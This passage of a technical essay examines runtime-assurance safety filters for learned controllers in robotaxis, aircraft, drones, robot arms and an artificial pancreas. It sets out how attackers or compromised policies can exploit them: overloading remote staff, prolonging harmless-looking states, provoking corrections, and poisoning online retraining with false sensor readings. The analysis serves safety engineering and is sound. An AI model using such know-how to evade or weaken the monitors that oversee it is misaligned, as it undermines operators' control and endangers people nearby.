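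Calling for human help may not solve the problem, because an attacker who forced many vehicles into their fallback at once could overload the remote staff. A power failure had a similar effect in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 darkened traffic signals, but some stopped at intersections. Waymo explained that its vehicles occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation and that a surge of requests had delayed the replies (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

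An aircraft can't stop in flight, so suppose its fallback controller circles at a safe height. It has fuel for 60 minutes, and the nearest runway is 20 minutes away. If a hostile policy keeps the fallback in charge for more than 40 minutes, the aircraft can no longer land safely, even though it has stayed clear of all obstacles. The designer has to include fuel in the state and make the fallback fly to the runway while there is still enough fuel to reach it. The recoverable set then correctly shrinks as the fuel runs down.

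Some fallback controllers continue part of the task. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* describes graded interventions and backup controllers that keep a spacecraft on its mission after the main controller issues an unsafe command. A car could pull over to the hard shoulder instead of stopping in its lane. But changing lanes requires information about the traffic alongside, so this fallback is harder to prove safe than full braking and gives an attacker more sensors to deceive.

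### Are these only performance problems?

Runtime assurance is meant to ensure safety, so wasted energy, worn parts and failed missions are arguably outside its scope. That is fair for a warehouse robot that can stand still indefinitely, if its safe set accounts for everyone nearby and nobody's health depends on its deliveries. In that case, the operator loses money until someone disconnects the policy.

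The objection fails for Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas, whose monitor guards only against low blood glucose. A compromised policy can propose zero insulin without triggering the monitor. A few minutes without insulin may only reduce performance, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets none for long enough becomes dangerously ill.

So the duration of the attack matters, and so does who is harmed. If an attacker could injure someone by prolonging a condition, the designer should treat that condition as a safety problem even if each moment of it looks harmless. Sudden braking can also injure a driver who runs into the vehicle from behind, even if the vehicle's specification doesn't mention following traffic.

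### Corrections that lead a healthy policy astray

A safety filter can also disrupt a policy that nobody has compromised. When the filter pushes a robot off its path, the robot can end up in states unlike those in its training data, where the network may respond badly. This is the same covariate shift that occurs in behavioural cloning. An attacker can exploit it without tampering with the network, for example by moving an object into the robot's way to provoke a correction.

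Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, studied the problem in diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of movements by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. Their remedy, path-consistent filtering, changes the robot's speed but not its path:

1. The policy generates a sequence of movements, and the filter computes a smooth trajectory through them.
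2. At each safety step, reachability analysis checks whether the robot can continue briefly along this trajectory and then stop without harming anyone.
3. If the check succeeds, the robot continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed, which also stays on the path.

The policy's input includes camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow or stationary robot doesn't look unfamiliar to it.

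On a block-sorting task where a person reached into the same area, a real arm completed 80% of 30 runs with the path-consistent filter, compared with 43% with a barrier filter that steered it away from the person. In simulation, the path-consistent filter's average success rate was 69% or 72%, depending on whether the robot was allowed gentle contact, compared with 4% for the barrier filter and 70% for the same setup with filtering turned off. Across all the real tasks, the policies succeeded about as often without a filter (79%) as with the path-consistent filter (80%), but they broke a safety limit in every unfiltered run and in none of the filtered ones.

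Römer and colleagues did not test the filter under attack. The filter should keep its corrections from disrupting an uncompromised policy, but a person can still hold up the robot for as long as they stay in its way. If the policy is compromised, the filter keeps the robot on the attacker's path and only slows it when people are near.

### Training with the filter in place

Another remedy is to apply the filter's corrections during training. A policy trained without the filter may keep outputting forbidden commands and lose time to the corrections. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this on a simulated drone following a figure of eight. The policy scored 222 out of 250 without a filter and 200 when they added one.

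Policies trained with the filter scored up to 214 under it. They also flew more smoothly, and in the best-scoring version their commands varied less than half as much. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the score from 264 to 316 out of 375. But a policy trained with ordinary penalties for breaking the limits scored 312, so most of that gain did not require the filter.

The policy can come to depend on the filter. The version that scored 214 with the filter scored only 31 without it. When the penalty for each correction was ten times as heavy, the score was 211 with or without the filter. Every policy still broke limits without it. This fits the finding by Phan and colleagues that policies need penalties to learn which commands are bad. Dependence does no harm while the filter is in place, but it makes an attack that bypasses the filter more damaging.

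In theory, a filter need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which changes a command only if the command would take the plant out of the largest possible recoverable set. This filter never changes a safe policy's commands, and it makes every other policy safe. The paper proves that the best policy found with the filter therefore achieves as much reward as the best safe policy. The theorem concerns the eventual result of training, not how long training takes, and real filters are usually more restrictive.

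By the same reasoning, a perfect filter limits a hostile policy to safe behaviours but permits all of them, so the policy can choose the one that harms the operator most. A more restrictive filter might rule that behaviour out, but it could also rule out the one that serves the operator best.

Training with the filter is more useful against opponents outside the machine. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two simulated four-legged robots raced to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Each policy then played a pool of others, and its weakness score was the strongest opponent's win rate minus that opponent's loss rate. The score was 0.11 for policies trained with the filter and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the eight alternatives.

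Four of those alternatives used the same filter, but only after training. The filter made them safer by up to 22 percentage points but hardly changed how often they won, because they kept producing commands that it had to correct. Against a human opponent, the robot trained with the filter won seven of ten rounds as attacker and seven of ten as defender.

The figure of 0.11 probably understates what a determined attacker could gain, since nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat the finished policy. The filter was also imperfect, and the robot broke a safety rule in 10% of the simulated games. The supporting theorem assumes perfect filters and opponents who also play safely.

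### Retraining on an attacker's data

Retraining a network while it is in use, as in Neural Simplex, can make the effects of a temporary attack last. Suppose an attacker makes the range sensor report a nearby obstacle on an empty road. Holding speed then appears to trigger the switching condition, so the retraining penalises it, and the network learns to drive very slowly. If the attacker instead makes the sensor overstate the distance to obstacles, dangerous commands close to an obstacle receive the ordinary reward, and the network learns to propose them. Once the readings are accurate again, the monitor will block those commands, but it will have to intervene more often than before the attack.

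The rover's reward function suggests that a few false readings could strongly affect retraining. It deducts 20,000 points for a command that triggers the switching condition and 101 for an ordinary step 5 metres from the target, so one penalty caused by a false reading counts as much as about 200 such steps. Neither Phan and colleagues nor Damare and colleagues tested retraining on false readings, so the size of the effect is unknown.

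An engineer can limit the damage by keeping trusted samples in the training data and by comparing each retrained policy with its predecessor before putting it in control. *FAITH* (2026), which also trains its policy through a filter, keeps earlier unsafe and near-boundary samples so that training still covers dangerous situations as the policy changes. It uses the same samples to train the filter and its backup controller. That is reasonable before deployment, but if a system kept training its filter in service, false readings could weaken the filter, and an attack that would otherwise only reduce performance could then cause a crash.
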